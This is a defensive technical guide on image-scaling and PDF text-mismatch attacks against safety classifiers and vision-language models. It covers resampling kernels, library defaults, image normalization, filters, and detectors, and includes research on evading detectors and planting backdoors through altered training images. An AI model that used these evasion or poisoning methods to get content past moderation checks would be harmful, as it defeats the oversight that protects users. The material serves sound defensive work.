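The researchers also wrote a scanner that inspects a PDF's internal structure for conditions that can make the two texts differ. It caught all 25 types of mismatch in their benchmark, although they had designed each rule for the type it caught. To measure false alarms, they ran it on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers.

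| What the scanner found | Web PDFs flagged | Academic papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement text for visible text | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Text that does not appear on the page | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Ambiguous reading order | 1.53% | 3.08% |
| Incomplete font data | 0.24% | 6.81% |

The last figure amounts to about 320 papers. Liu and Ming inspected 30 randomly chosen font warnings and found all of them harmless, mostly by-products of the typesetting system TeX. They recommend using the scanner to pick out files that need a closer look, and advise against blocking a file based on the scanner's result alone.

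The scanner's main advantage is speed. It took under 0.3 seconds per academic paper, while rendering the pages and running text recognition took over 20 seconds on the same machine. For the whole collection, the scanner took less than 24 minutes and the other method more than 26 hours. A service whose model can read page images directly can skip the text recognition. As a longer-term defence, Liu and Ming suggest comparing the rendered page with the extracted text and blocking any difference the service has not approved.

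### Harmless test files

An operator can test how each component in the inventory handles these features by sending it ordinary files with known contents. Saving the decoded array gives the clearest answer. If a provider doesn't allow that, the operator can ask the model to describe what it received.

| Feature | Test file | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A logo with a soft shadow and no background | A solid block instead of a shadow means the component discarded transparency; otherwise the surrounding colour is the background it used |
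| Orientation | A phone photo of an arrow pointing up, with an orientation tag | A sideways arrow means the component ignored the tag |
| Colour profile | A photo of bright fruit saved with a wide-gamut profile | Duller colours than in a photo viewer suggest that the component ignored the profile |
| Animation | Frames numbered 1, 2 and 3 | The numbers reported are the frames received |
| Embedded preview | A cropped photo that still has its old preview | The uncropped scene means the component used the preview |
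| Gain map | An HDR phone photo of a lit lamp | A gain map in the file that visitors download means some of them see an HDR version |
| PDF text | A scanned page whose text layer has a known mistake | An answer that repeats the mistake came from the text layer |

Liu and Ming used harmless PDFs in a similar way. Each of the 16 PDF programs they tested extracted a different combination of text from a four-page file with known marker words. In a live service, other software may alter the text afterwards, so they treat the result as evidence of how the service extracts text, not as proof of which program it runs.

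### Making the normalized copy

The order of the steps matters, because deleting information too early can make a correct rendering impossible.

1. **Decode the upload once.** Use a maintained library, since files from strangers can exploit bugs in old decoders. Run it in an isolated process with a limit on image size, and reject files that it cannot decode.
2. **Apply the orientation tag and the colour profile.** Turn the picture upright and convert it to sRGB, the web's usual colour space, at 8 bits per colour. If the server deletes the EXIF data first, a sideways photo stays sideways for every recipient.
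3. **Settle which picture to keep.** Select one frame of an animation, or extract all of them as separate images. Remove embedded previews and gain maps, and draw each PDF page as an image.
4. **Flatten the transparency.** Blend the picture onto the background colour that the public page will use. The library should do the arithmetic, because formats store transparent colours differently.
5. **Re-encode the pixels as a new, plain file.** Copy nothing else from the upload. Re-encoding also disturbs some kinds of hidden data, though it is no complete defence against them.
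6. **Give the new file to everyone.** The hash matcher, the safety classifier, the guarded model, human reviewers and the public should all receive it, and the server should make its thumbnails from it.

If the file is in Android's format, removing the gain map in step 3 leaves a standard-range image. ISO's standard also has metadata for the HDR range of the baseline image, so in other files the baseline may itself be HDR. The server should explicitly convert such an image to standard range. Shen and colleagues confirm that the difference between versions disappears when a platform discards gain maps or converts uploads to standard range.

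If step 5 saves the image in a lossless format such as PNG, every component gets the same pixels, whichever library it uses. However, a photo of 4000 by 3000 pixels contains 36 million bytes of colour data, and as a PNG it can easily exceed a provider's upload limit. A high-quality JPEG is smaller, but different decoders produce slightly different pixels from it. Those differences are acceptable for most moderation. A service that needs exact agreement can scale the image down first and then save it as a PNG.

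The original file has to be inaccessible to visitors and agents. If visitors can still download it from an old web address, or an agent can open it from a shared folder, the safety classifier has checked a different file from the one they use. An image delivery network that recompresses or converts pictures on request creates the same problem, so the operator should switch that function off or screen its output.

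Normalization does not remove differences that arise later, when each model's software resizes the copy.

### Screening every version instead

Some services cannot flatten everything, such as a photo-sharing site that advertises HDR or a sticker shop that needs transparent backgrounds. They can instead keep these features and screen every version they will show.

The number of renderings grows quickly. A transparent sticker that appears in light mode and dark mode, on standard and HDR screens, has at least four. If the sticker is an animation with 40 frames, it has at least 160. Some features make it impossible to list every rendering. A gain map produces a continuous range of pictures as the screen's spare brightness changes, and another site can put any colour behind a transparent image.

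Screening each version for prohibited content also misses differences between versions that are each harmless. For example, two versions of an invoice may show different email addresses, neither of which breaks a content policy. Shen and colleagues therefore propose comparing the versions with each other or giving people and agents the same verified version.

Normalization is the better default for most services, especially where an agent acts on images. It requires one decision per feature and keeps working when a provider changes its decoder. A service can make exceptions for features its users need if it controls how they appear. The sticker shop could fix two background colours and screen both, and still remove previews and gain maps. A site that keeps HDR has a harder task because it must screen both the standard and full HDR versions and check that they show the same scene.

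### What normalization costs

The most visible loss is HDR quality. Sunsets and lamps look flatter on an HDR screen, and a service that keeps only the normalized copy cannot restore them later. Flattened logos appear in a white box in dark mode. Animations become still pictures unless the service rebuilds them from the frames it has checked. PDF pages saved as images no longer support search or screen readers, so a service with blind users needs to generate new text from the images.

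Re-encoding also removes provenance metadata, such as Content Credentials, a signed record of an image's origin and edits. Copying the record into the new file does not help, because the signature no longer matches the contents. A service can verify the record before normalization and show the result beside the picture, or sign a new record. Captions and photographers' credits also need to be preserved. Losing the GPS location that many phones store is usually an advantage.

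Because recompression can blur small text, the safety classifier should check the file after its last compression. Keeping originals for appeals or legal reports takes more storage and requires strict access controls. Photographs add only modest computing time, since each needs one more decoding and encoding, but long PDFs can add a significant amount.

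## Choosing a resizing method that uses every pixel

Even when every component starts from the same normalized copy, the image each model receives depends on the resampling method its software uses. Some methods compute each output pixel from all the source pixels it replaces, while others use only a few of them.

### How skipping pixels changes a picture

The simplest way to halve an image's width is to keep every second column. If the image alternates between black and white columns, each one pixel wide, the result is solid black or solid white, depending on which column the method starts from. Averaging each pair of neighbouring columns instead gives an even grey, which is roughly how the stripes look from across a room.

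The solid black image is wrong because the columns the software kept do not represent the ones it dropped, even though every pixel in it is an accurate copy of a source pixel.

With broader stripes, the error can be harder to notice. Suppose the stripes repeat every 10 pixels and the software keeps every ninth pixel. Each kept pixel then falls one pixel earlier in the pattern than the last, so a full cycle takes ten kept pixels, which span 90 pixels of the original. Relative to the rest of the picture, the stripes in the small image are nine times as broad as the real ones. This is called aliasing. A University of Rochester lecture on sampling describes it as fine detail disappearing and coming back as errors in the coarse structure. *Resampling*, a chapter of an MIT textbook, shows a photograph of a glass building in which the rows of windows turn into wide bands across the facade.

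The sampling theorem gives the condition for avoiding this. A grid needs at least two samples for each cycle of the finest detail in the image:

f_T ≥ 2 · f_max

Here f_T is the number of samples per unit of length, and f_max is the number of cycles per unit of length in the finest detail. The one-pixel columns complete a cycle every two pixels, so the original grid only just meets the condition. Halving the width leaves one sample per cycle. When a grid fails the condition, different patterns can produce the same samples, and nobody can tell from the small image which pattern the large one contained.

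Shrinking an image by careless sampling can create false patterns. Antialiasing prevents this by blurring the image first, just enough to remove detail that the new grid cannot hold. That detail is still lost, so small print in a scanned contract is unreadable either way, but with antialiasing it becomes a smooth grey.

### How a kernel weights the source pixels

In practice, software blurs and samples in a single step. For each output pixel, it finds the matching position in the source image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels around that position. The set of weights is the kernel, and the kernel width is the number of source pixels it covers along one axis. The kernel moves by the scaling ratio for each new output pixel, so with a width of 2 and a ratio of 10, it covers two pixels and skips the next eight.

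Quiring and colleagues illustrate this with a bilinear kernel of width 2 that reduces a row of nine pixels to two. The first output pixel is the average of the third and fourth source pixels, and the second is a copy of the seventh. The other six source pixels have no effect on the result.

The common methods differ in the shape of their kernels. Nearest-neighbour resampling gives one pixel all the weight. The bilinear kernel is a triangle, with the most weight at the centre. Bicubic and Lanczos kernels are wider curves that dip below zero on either side, which sharpens edges but can leave faint halos around them. Area averaging gives equal weight to every pixel in the block that the output pixel replaces.

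A kernel can cover every pixel and still give some of them much more influence than others. For example, when TensorFlow's *tf.image.resize* reduces five rows to three with the default bilinear method, the middle row has a total weight of 1, summed over the three output rows. The first and last rows have two-thirds each, and the second and fourth have one-third each. Area averaging would give each row three-fifths.

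This imbalance is the root cause of image-scaling attacks. An attacker can control the small image by changing only the few pixels with most of the weight, and the large image still looks normal because the many pixels with little or no weight stay the same. The imbalance also lowers image quality when there is no attacker. The standard fix for both problems is to widen the kernel in proportion to the scaling ratio. According to *Resampling*, a fivefold reduction should use a neighbourhood about five pixels wide for each output pixel.

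### The share of source pixels that counts

Quiring and colleagues give a formula that lets a developer check any resizing method quickly:

r ≤ (σh · σv) / (βh · βv)

The share of source pixels that affect the small image is r. The kernel widths are σh horizontally and σv vertically, and the corresponding scaling ratios are βh and βv.

Suppose software reduces an image from 2240 by 2240 pixels to 224 by 224. The width and height ratios are both 10, so the denominator is 100.

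| Method | Kernel width | Share of source pixels used |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | At most 1% |
| Bilinear, fixed width | 2 | At most 4% |
| Bicubic, fixed width | 4 | At most 16% |
| Area averaging | 10 | All |
| Bilinear, widened with the ratio | 20 | All, with overlap |

The source image has about 5 million pixels, and nearest-neighbour resampling uses 50,176 of them, one for each pixel of the result. The formula gives 400% for the widened bilinear kernel. A value above 100% means that neighbouring kernels overlap, so a single source pixel contributes to several output pixels. This makes the small image harder to control, because a change meant for one output pixel also alters its neighbours.

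The share of pixels used falls with the square of the ratio. If the upload were 4480 pixels wide and high, the fixed bilinear kernel would use at most 1% of it instead of 4%. Uploaders choose the image's size, so they can influence this share unless the service limits upload dimensions.

Larger model inputs reduce the problem but do not remove it. Resizing the 4000 by 3000 photograph from the inventory example to 896 by 896 shrinks its width by a factor of about 4.5 and its height by about 3.3. A fixed bilinear kernel would use at most 27% of the photograph's pixels at that size, and at most 1.7% for a classifier with a 224 by 224 input.

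### Differences between libraries

Quiring and colleagues found the kernel widths by reading the source code of three imaging libraries that machine-learning frameworks relied on: OpenCV 4.1, TensorFlow 1.14 and Pillow 6.0. In this table, β is the scaling ratio.

| Method | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
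| Lanczos | 8 | not available | 6β |
| Area averaging | β | β | β |

In all three libraries, area averaging widens its kernel as the reduction ratio grows, but bilinear and bicubic resampling do so only in Pillow. A fixed kernel skips pixels once the ratio exceeds its width, so in a fivefold reduction OpenCV's bicubic method skips some pixels, while Pillow's uses them all. An inventory that lists only "bilinear" or "bicubic" is therefore incomplete, because two components can use methods with the same name and produce different pictures from the same file.

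Since then PyTorch has changed its default. Its image library, torchvision, accepts either Pillow images or tensors, the arrays of numbers that models work on. Before version 0.17, it antialiased Pillow images by default but not tensors, so the result depended on whether a developer resized an image before or after converting it to a tensor. According to PyTorch's *Resize*, version 0.17 turned antialiasing on by default for tensors too, for the bilinear and bicubic methods. Installations with older versions still resize tensors without antialiasing by default.

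TensorFlow still had antialiasing off by default in its 2024 documentation. Keras 3, a higher-level library, also has it off by default, according to *Resize images to size using the specified interpolation method*, the manual page for its R version, keras3. OpenCV's *Geometric Image Transformations* recommends area averaging for shrinking images, but the resize function it describes defaults to bilinear interpolation, so developers have to change the default to get a good method.

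According to Pillow's *Concepts*, the library's bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos methods compute each output pixel from every source pixel that may contribute to it. Lohn credited Pillow's resistance to shrinking images in several stages, but according to the release notes, Pillow has used a flexible kernel for these methods since version 2.7.0, and developers no longer need to shrink in stages to keep the quality. Developers can still get nearest-neighbour resampling unintentionally in two cases. Version 6.0 used it if a developer called the library directly without naming a method, but newer versions use bicubic. Pillow also always uses it for images with a limited colour palette, such as many GIFs, unless the software first converts them to full colour. Making a normalized copy includes that conversion.

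| Library | Default for shrinking | Setting that uses every pixel |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | Bilinear, fixed width | Area averaging |
| TensorFlow | Bilinear, antialiasing off | Antialiasing on, or area averaging |
| Keras 3 | Bilinear, antialiasing off | Antialiasing on |
| PyTorch (torchvision 0.17 or later) | Bilinear, antialiasing on | The default |
| Pillow | Bicubic, widened with the ratio | Any method except nearest-neighbour |

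Turning on antialiasing has no effect on nearest-neighbour resampling in TensorFlow or PyTorch, so a configuration that sets both looks safe but still skips pixels.

The image processors for open VLMs mostly call Pillow or torchvision, so most of them antialias with current versions of those libraries. Hugging Face's configuration files identify the resizing method by its Pillow number, such as 2 for bilinear and 3 for bicubic. The number doesn't show whether antialiasing is on, because that depends on the library that does the resizing. A team that rewrites the processor for speed can end up with a fixed kernel under the same number. Lohn found an early case in an alternative version of torchvision, whose developers had replaced Pillow with the faster OpenCV and adopted OpenCV's vulnerable default.

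### What people noticed

Quiring and colleagues tested how much these differences matter. They used VGG19, an image classifier with a 224 by 224 input, and photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They altered 600 photographs so that each would turn into a photograph of something else when shrunk. The scaling ratios were between 2 and 10, split into five ranges with 120 photographs in each.

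An alteration counted as a success only if the classifier recognized the hidden subject in the small image and a person saw only the original subject in the large one. The researchers judged the first condition from the classifier's five most likely labels. For the second, they showed each of 36 participants three altered photographs per range. Participants said whether they could see the original subject, the hidden subject or something unrelated, and could choose more than one.

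The first condition held for every library. The lowest rate was 87%, for Pillow's bilinear method, where some pairs of photographs had no workable solution. Whether the second condition held depended on the library. The participants missed most of the alterations with OpenCV and TensorFlow at ratios above 5, but they spotted the hidden subject every time with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods.

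With a wide kernel, an attacker can still control the small image, but only by changing so much of the large image that the changes show. This is a useful defence because the attack is only useful if the large image looks innocent. Someone who didn't mind being noticed could upload the hidden picture openly, and the safety classifier would classify it like any other image.

### Area averaging against informed attackers

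Quiring and colleagues tested area averaging against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and adjusts to it. The existing attack does not apply to area averaging, so they designed two new ones and gave the attacker full knowledge of the method and the output size. Both attacks made the classifier recognize the attacker's chosen subject in every image, but they also left that subject visible at full size.

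To measure the damage to the large image, they used the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of similarity in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixel values of the two images, and 255 is the highest possible pixel value. A higher PSNR means a closer match. The last column of the table converts each figure back into a typical difference between pixel values.

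| Case | PSNR | Typical difference, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' threshold for a strong match | 25 dB | 14 |
| The threshold below which they counted an attack as failed | 15 dB | 45 |
| Area averaging, two attacks (averages) | 8.6 and 6.7 dB | 95 and 118 |
| The same attacks with the best-matched photographs (averages) | 16 and 12 dB | 40 and 64 |

One of the attacks changed as few pixels as possible, but it still had to change about half of them in most images and 28% in the easiest cases.

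The last row of the table describes a harder test. The researchers paired each hidden picture with the original that already looked most like it, rather than with a random one, and kept the 100 best pairs. One of the two averages, 16 dB, is slightly above their threshold for failure, but they still judged that the attack had failed because they could see the hidden subject when they inspected the images. They did not show these images to the participants, so the evidence that people would notice is weaker for area averaging than for Pillow.

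The researchers tried subtler alterations against Pillow at ratios between 4 and 5, on 120 pairs of photographs for each method. None succeeded against the bilinear method. One succeeded against the bicubic method, but it left obvious traces of the hidden picture. In the attacks on both Pillow and area averaging, alterations large enough to control the result were easy to see.

Both defences leave faint specks in the small image because the altered pixels still contribute to the averages. The specks are too weak to produce the hidden subject, but they sometimes prevent the classifier from recognizing the original one.

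### Repairing the pixels that matter

To remove those traces as well, Quiring and colleagues designed a defence that repairs an image before the software shrinks it. It works with any resizing method, including nearest-neighbour. The defence uses the method and the output size to calculate which source pixels the method will use. It replaces each of these pixels with a value from a window around it, which is twice as wide as the horizontal scaling ratio and twice as high as the vertical one. It ignores the other pixels in the window that the method will use, since an attacker may have altered those too.

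The selective median filter takes the middle value in the window. Suppose five pixels have values of 100, 101, 102, 103 and 255, and an attacker set the last one. Their average is 132, which is visibly too bright, but their median is 102. To move the median to a chosen value, an attacker has to change about half the pixels in the window.

The selective random filter picks one pixel from the window at random, which is faster than the median filter but noisier. In the 2240-pixel square example, each window has 400 pixels. Before nearest-neighbour resampling, the median filter would process about 20 million values per colour, while the random filter would pick about 50,000.

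Neither filter let any of the earlier alterations through. The researchers also measured how often the classifier identified altered photographs correctly after the repair, and how often the filters left its answer unchanged on unaltered photographs. The ranges cover seven combinations of library and resizing method.

| Filter | Altered photographs | Unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Selective median | 99.6% to 100% | 98.9% to 99.6% |
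| Selective random | 88.1% to 97.7% | 89.1% to 98.0% |

The random filter's effect on unaltered photographs looks large for a moderation service, though the researchers describe it as a small loss that may be acceptable where speed matters. At the low end of the range, the filter would change the answer for about 11 in every 100 harmless uploads, compared with about 1 in 100 for the median filter. Not all of those changes would lead to a wrong moderation decision, because a safety classifier chooses among a few policies, while VGG19 chooses among a thousand kinds of object. An operator would still need a strong reason to accept that many changed answers.

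Speed is rarely a reason to use a method that skips pixels. The researchers timed each method on 2,000 images using a 2.4 GHz server processor. Area averaging and both filters took noticeably longer than nearest-neighbour resampling, but the filters were still almost ten times as fast as running VGG19. A modern VLM needs far more computation per image, so the extra time would be a smaller share of the total.

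The filters also worked against attackers who knew about them. An attacker had to rewrite about 40% of the pixels in each window to get the hidden subject past the median filter, and more to get it past the random filter. Rewriting even 20% left clear traces. Participants who viewed the images made to defeat the median filter noticed the hidden subject in the vast majority of cases. The researchers attributed the exceptions to distortion so heavy that it was hard to recognize anything in particular.

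These results are not a guarantee. The researchers proved that their attack on the median filter makes the fewest possible changes when the windows do not overlap, but that number depends on the two pictures. The attacker needs to change less if the original already resembles the hidden picture, so the researchers could not derive a limit that holds for all images.

Both filters need the exact resizing method and output size. An operator can't use one with a commercial model whose provider doesn't publish its resizing method, unless the operator shrinks the image first. If a new release of a local model changes the input size, the filter will repair the wrong pixels until somebody updates it.

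A resizing method that resists hidden pictures does not by itself secure the whole system. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* later found that four of five scaling defences still had weaknesses that an attacker could exploit by targeting the resizing step and the model together, so an operator has to test the two together.

### What antialiasing costs in accuracy

Lohn tested the simplest defence, turning on TensorFlow's antialiasing option. The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two classifiers, Inception V3 (299 by 299 pixel input) and VGG16 (224 by 224). Each altered image was 2000 by 2000 pixels and contained a second photograph meant to appear only at Inception's input size. The table shows how often each classifier's top prediction matched the visible subject and how often it matched the hidden one.

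| Images and setting | Inception, visible | Inception, hidden | VGG16, visible | VGG16, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, antialiasing off | 86.9% | – | 71.3% | – |
| Altered, antialiasing off | 0.2% | 86.6% | 34.3% | 0.0% |
| Unaltered, antialiasing on | 85.0% | – | 69.0% | – |
| Altered, antialiasing on | 82.1% | 0.3% | 67.7% | 0.1% |

Inception recognized the hidden photographs about as well without antialiasing as if they had been shown openly, but no more often than chance once antialiasing was applied. Antialiasing lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 2 percentage points, which Lohn attributes to blurring. Accuracy on altered images fell another 3 points, probably because averaging leaves faint specks.

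The images were not aimed at VGG16's input size, and it never recognized the hidden photographs. Its accuracy on the visible ones still fell by half, because stray pixels from the hidden photographs ended up in its smaller images. Anyone who runs several models on the same uploads can therefore see one model's accuracy fall suddenly as a side effect of images aimed at another. Lohn also showed that one file could give two classifiers with different input sizes two different subjects, both different from the one a person sees.

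The attacker in this test did not adapt to antialiasing, so the near-zero rates in the bottom row show only that antialiasing defeats images made for a resizer without it. The adaptive attacks on Pillow, whose bilinear and bicubic methods work on the same principle, are stronger evidence. Lohn warns that antialiasing can make resizing orders of magnitude slower for large images, so a service with many large uploads should time antialiased resizing before switching.

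Blurring may explain only part of the 2-point loss. A model may also do slightly worse on images resized differently from those it was trained on. An operator who changes the resizing method for an installed classifier should retest the classifier on labelled images, and may need to adjust its flagging threshold.

### Choosing and checking a setting

The best methods for security and for image quality differ. In Pillow's documentation, "box", its name for area averaging, gets one star for quality when shrinking images, bilinear gets one, bicubic three and Lanczos four. The speed ratings are roughly reversed, with four stars for box and one for Lanczos. Area averaging is the easiest method to analyse because it treats all pixels alike, but it can soften the edges of letters, which is a problem for services that read screenshots.

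For such a service, Pillow's bicubic method is a reasonable choice. The participants spotted every hidden subject with it, and Quiring and colleagues left Lanczos out of their tests because it gave comparable results. OpenCV doesn't widen its bicubic kernel, so area averaging is the better choice there. The median filter makes sense when an operator can't replace a vulnerable resizer, or when the classifier must correctly identify an altered image's original subject.

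The operator has to use the chosen method every time the image is shrunk. If a thumbnailer uses nearest-neighbour resampling and the classifier reads the thumbnail, antialiasing in the classifier's software can't correct the picture, because the thumbnailer has already discarded the pixels it would need. Using the method at every step still doesn't remove coarse shapes that emerge at small size.

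A simple test shows how many source pixels an installed resizer uses. Lohn took a black image of 100 by 100 pixels, lit one pixel at a time, shrank the image to 5 by 5 and recorded the brightness of one output pixel. With antialiasing off, only four source pixels had any effect, each contributing a quarter of its brightness. With antialiasing on, many pixels contributed a little. An operator can run the same test on any resizer that returns its output, at the scaling ratio the service uses.

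A quicker check is to shrink a picture of concentric rings that get finer towards the edge. *Resampling* uses this pattern, called a zone plate, to compare methods. A good method turns the finest rings into smooth grey, and a poor one produces bold rings that were not in the original. One-pixel stripes are less reliable because a bilinear kernel of width 2 can land on one black and one white column every time, which gives the correct grey even though the kernel skips most of the image.

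## Detecting images altered to change when shrunk

A resizing method that uses every pixel stops a hidden picture from appearing, but it does not alert the operator that somebody tried to send one. The safety classifier receives an ordinary-looking photograph and approves it, and the logs contain no record of the attempt.

### When safe resizing is not enough

*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) gives several reasons to look for altered images as well. A team that trains a model on public images needs to know whether it can trust them, and a team that publishes a dataset can't control how other people will shrink its images. A live service may want to notice an attack in progress and find the account behind it. Some companies depend on a closed product whose resizer they can't change. They should shrink each image safely before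 the product receives it, but not every product allows this.

The researchers also mention speed. A service could check each image once and then use a fast, unsafe resizer, but this would save little time compared with how long a modern VLM takes to run.

### Looking for regular peaks

Resizing methods that skip pixels sample the image at regular intervals, so an attacker has to change pixels at those same intervals. The changes form a grid that is hard to notice in the picture but easy to find in its frequency spectrum, which describes the image as a sum of waves. Broad shapes appear near the centre of the spectrum and fine detail towards the edges. A pattern that repeats at a fixed distance, such as this grid, produces a bright point, or peak.

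The resize dimensions determine where the peaks should be. If software shrinks an image from height m to height m′, the scaling ratio β is m / m′. Changes that are β pixels apart repeat m / β times over the height of the image, which is m′ times. The peaks therefore lie at multiples of m′ from the centre, and the same holds for the width:

(u, v) = (c_m + k₁ · m′, c_n + k₂ · n′)

c_m and c_n mark the centre of the spectrum, n′ is the width after shrinking, and k₁ and k₂ are whole numbers between −β/2 and β/2 for their axis. For an image of 1120 by 1120 pixels that shrinks to 224 by 224, the ratio β is 5 and each k runs from −2 to 2, which gives a grid of 25 positions, 224 steps apart. The detector ignores the central position because every image's spectrum is bright there.

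Quiring and colleagues built two detectors on this formula. "Peak spectrum" averages the brightness in a small window around each predicted position and ranks the result against the rest of the spectrum. "Peak distance" divides the spectrum into one tile per position and measures how far the brightest point in each tile is from the predicted position. Both require only the image's dimensions before and after resizing, not whether the resizer is bilinear or bicubic.

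### Comparing the image with a processed copy

Spatial methods work on the pixels directly. The simplest method shrinks the image with the system's own resizer, enlarges the result to the original size and compares it with the upload. An ordinary photograph will be blurred but still recognizable after this, while an altered image will have become a different picture.

Another method cleans the image with the selective median or random filter from *Adversarial Preprocessing*. Both filters take the pixels that the resizer will use and replace them with values from their neighbours. If the cleaned copy differs a lot from the upload, somebody has probably changed those pixels.

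Both methods need a measure of similarity. PSNR, the measure in decibels that the 2020 study used, compares two images pixel by pixel. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and structure:

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + c₁)(2σ_AB + c₂) / ((μ_A² + μ_B² + c₁)(σ_A² + σ_B² + c₂))

For images A and B, μ is an image's average brightness and σ² is its variance, which reflects contrast. The covariance, σ_AB, reflects how much the light and dark areas of the two images coincide. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by values near zero. Identical images score 1.

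The more accurate measure depends on the detection method. With the median filter, SSIM gave an accuracy of 99.8% and PSNR 94.3%. With shrinking and re-enlarging, PSNR gave 98.5% and SSIM 76.2%.

To detect alterations that cover only a small area, the researchers compared the images patch by patch and looked for a patch that differed much more than the others. In a comparison of whole images, the unchanged pixels would hide the difference.

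### How well the detectors did

The test covered seven combinations of library and resizing method: nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic in OpenCV and TensorFlow, and nearest-neighbour in Pillow. For each, the researchers used 585 altered photographs that met both conditions of a successful attack and 585 ordinary ones. All came from ImageNet, and the output size was 224 by 224. The researchers used half the images to set each detector's threshold for a 1% false positive rate and the other half to measure its accuracy.

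Half the test images were ordinary, so a detector that flags nothing is 50% accurate. The accuracy figures therefore look better than the share of altered images caught. The last column of the table gives that share for small areas, calculated from the reported accuracy and false positive rate.

| Detector | Accuracy, whole image changed | Accuracy, small area changed | Small-area alterations caught |
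|---|---|---|---|
| Peak distance | 100% | 81.0% | 63% |
| Peak spectrum | 99.9% | 89.8% | 81% |
| Median filter, SSIM | 99.8% | 50.2% | 1% |
| Shrink and re-enlarge, PSNR | 98.5% | 49.7% | 0% |
| Patches, only the pixels the resizer uses | 96.5% | 76.4% | 54% |
| Patches, shrunken images | 50.0% | 75.7% | 53% |
| Minimum filter, SSIM (earlier method) | 85.2% | 49.8% | 1% |
| Peak counting (earlier method) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% |

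Several methods are close to perfect when the whole image changes. The two peak detectors raised no false alarms, but each was tested on only about 293 ordinary images, so the actual false positive rate could still be up to about 1%. The peak detectors were still 99.7% accurate when the hidden picture was a faint overlay at 30% opacity, while the accuracy of the median filter with SSIM fell to 93.5%.

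The small-area test used a black box of 225 pixels, less than 0.5% of the shrunken image. Peak spectrum was about 90% accurate, but it still missed roughly one altered image in five. It did better with a larger black circle (93.0%) and worse with a rainbow-coloured box (78.8%), whose mixed colours leave weaker peaks. Setting the threshold with one shape and testing with another changed the accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so an operator does not need to guess the exact shape in advance.

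The best detector for small areas also depends on the resizer. In TensorFlow, the detector that examines only the pixels the resizer uses was 86.2% accurate with nearest-neighbour resampling, slightly above peak spectrum's 84.8%. With bicubic resampling, its accuracy fell to 62.0%, while peak spectrum's rose to 93.5%. Bicubic resampling uses a wider kernel, so an attacker must change more pixels, which strengthens the peaks but leaves the filter with more to reconstruct.

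### Attackers who know about the detector

The ranking reverses when the attacker adapts. The researchers found that further changes to an altered image can mask the regular peaks.

Against whole-image alterations, peak spectrum's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 63% under strong masking, but the classifier then recognized the hidden subject in only 84% of cases, and the large image lost brightness and contrast. Peak distance was easier to defeat, as its accuracy fell to 62% while the alteration still worked in 99% of cases. When the alterations covered only small areas, accuracy fell to 49% for peak spectrum and 33% for peak distance, and the masking did not make the alterations less effective.

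Shrinking and re-enlarging should be much harder to evade. Enlarging uses each pixel of the small image several times, so a different picture in the small image has to reappear in the enlarged one. The researchers confirmed this reuse of pixels in the code of all three libraries. The filter-based detectors should be as resistant as *Adversarial Preprocessing* found the filters themselves to be. Both points are inferred from how the methods work, and the 2023 study did not run new adaptive attacks on the spatial detectors.

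The argument also does not apply to every spatial method. An early detector compared the brightness histograms of the upload and the re-enlarged copy. Histograms do not record where each pixel is, and Quiring and Rieck (2020) showed in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* that an adaptive attacker could exploit this to lower the detection rate significantly. PSNR compares pixels at the same position, so it does not have this weakness. Patch-based detectors may have a different weakness, since an attacker could spread a change over several patches, but the researchers did not test this.

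Quiring and colleagues therefore recommend using frequency and spatial detectors together. For whole-image changes, a majority vote among the four best detectors caught every altered image with no false alarms. For small areas, combining the best frequency detector with the best spatial one caught 86% at a false positive rate of 2%. Peak spectrum alone does almost as well at a similar false positive rate, so the benefit of the combination is that an attacker must evade two different checks. Small changes by an informed attacker remain the main weakness, because masking defeats the frequency detectors and no test has shown that the patch detectors can withstand such an attack.

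### Decamouflage and the failure of peak counting

The earlier methods in the table come from *Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), which takes a majority vote among three detectors. One shrinks and re-enlarges the image, one applies a filter that keeps the darkest pixel in each neighbourhood, and one counts the bright points in the frequency spectrum. The researchers set the thresholds on one image collection and tested them on 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 altered images from another. Accuracy was 99.9% when they set the thresholds using examples of the attack and 99.8% when they used only ordinary images. A check took less than 174 milliseconds on average on a desktop PC.

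Peak counting alone reached 98.9% in that test but did no better than chance in 2023. It treats more than one peak anywhere in the spectrum as a sign of an attack, but ordinary pictures can also have several. Quiring and colleagues give the example of a car's radiator grille. When they limited false alarms to the same level as the other detectors, peak counting flagged no altered images. Deriving a new threshold from the data raised its accuracy to 76.7%, still far below the detectors that check specific parts of the spectrum.

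Shrinking and re-enlarging held up much better. Kim and colleagues had preferred mean squared error to PSNR for measuring the difference, but the 2023 study found that the two detect equally well, as expected, because PSNR is calculated from mean squared error. The study attributes the earlier result to a probable programming error. It tested the three detectors separately, so it does not show how well the majority vote would have done on the harder images.

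### The risk to training data

Altered images in a training set can plant a backdoor, which makes a model behave normally until a particular pattern appears in its input. A person checking the set sees a correctly labelled picture, but the model learns from the different image that appears after shrinking. This is a serious risk for a company that trains its safety classifier on user uploads, because the backdoor would let images with that pattern through long after the company had deleted the altered files.

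Quiring and Rieck tested the two detectors available at the time, using a model that takes 32 by 32 pixel images. Neither reliably found small backdoor patterns. When the alteration was a faint blend over the whole image, the histogram detector caught 94.5% of altered images at a false positive rate of 1%, and the other, based on where each shade appears, caught 48.2%.

A dataset scan also has to cover more than one input size. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning*, showed that a single altered file can affect models with up to five different input sizes. A file that passes a check for 224 by 224 may still change when shrunk to 448 by 448. Teams should scan for every size they plan to use, and shrink the images safely whatever the scan finds. If they do both, a file the scan misses does little harm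 in their own training.

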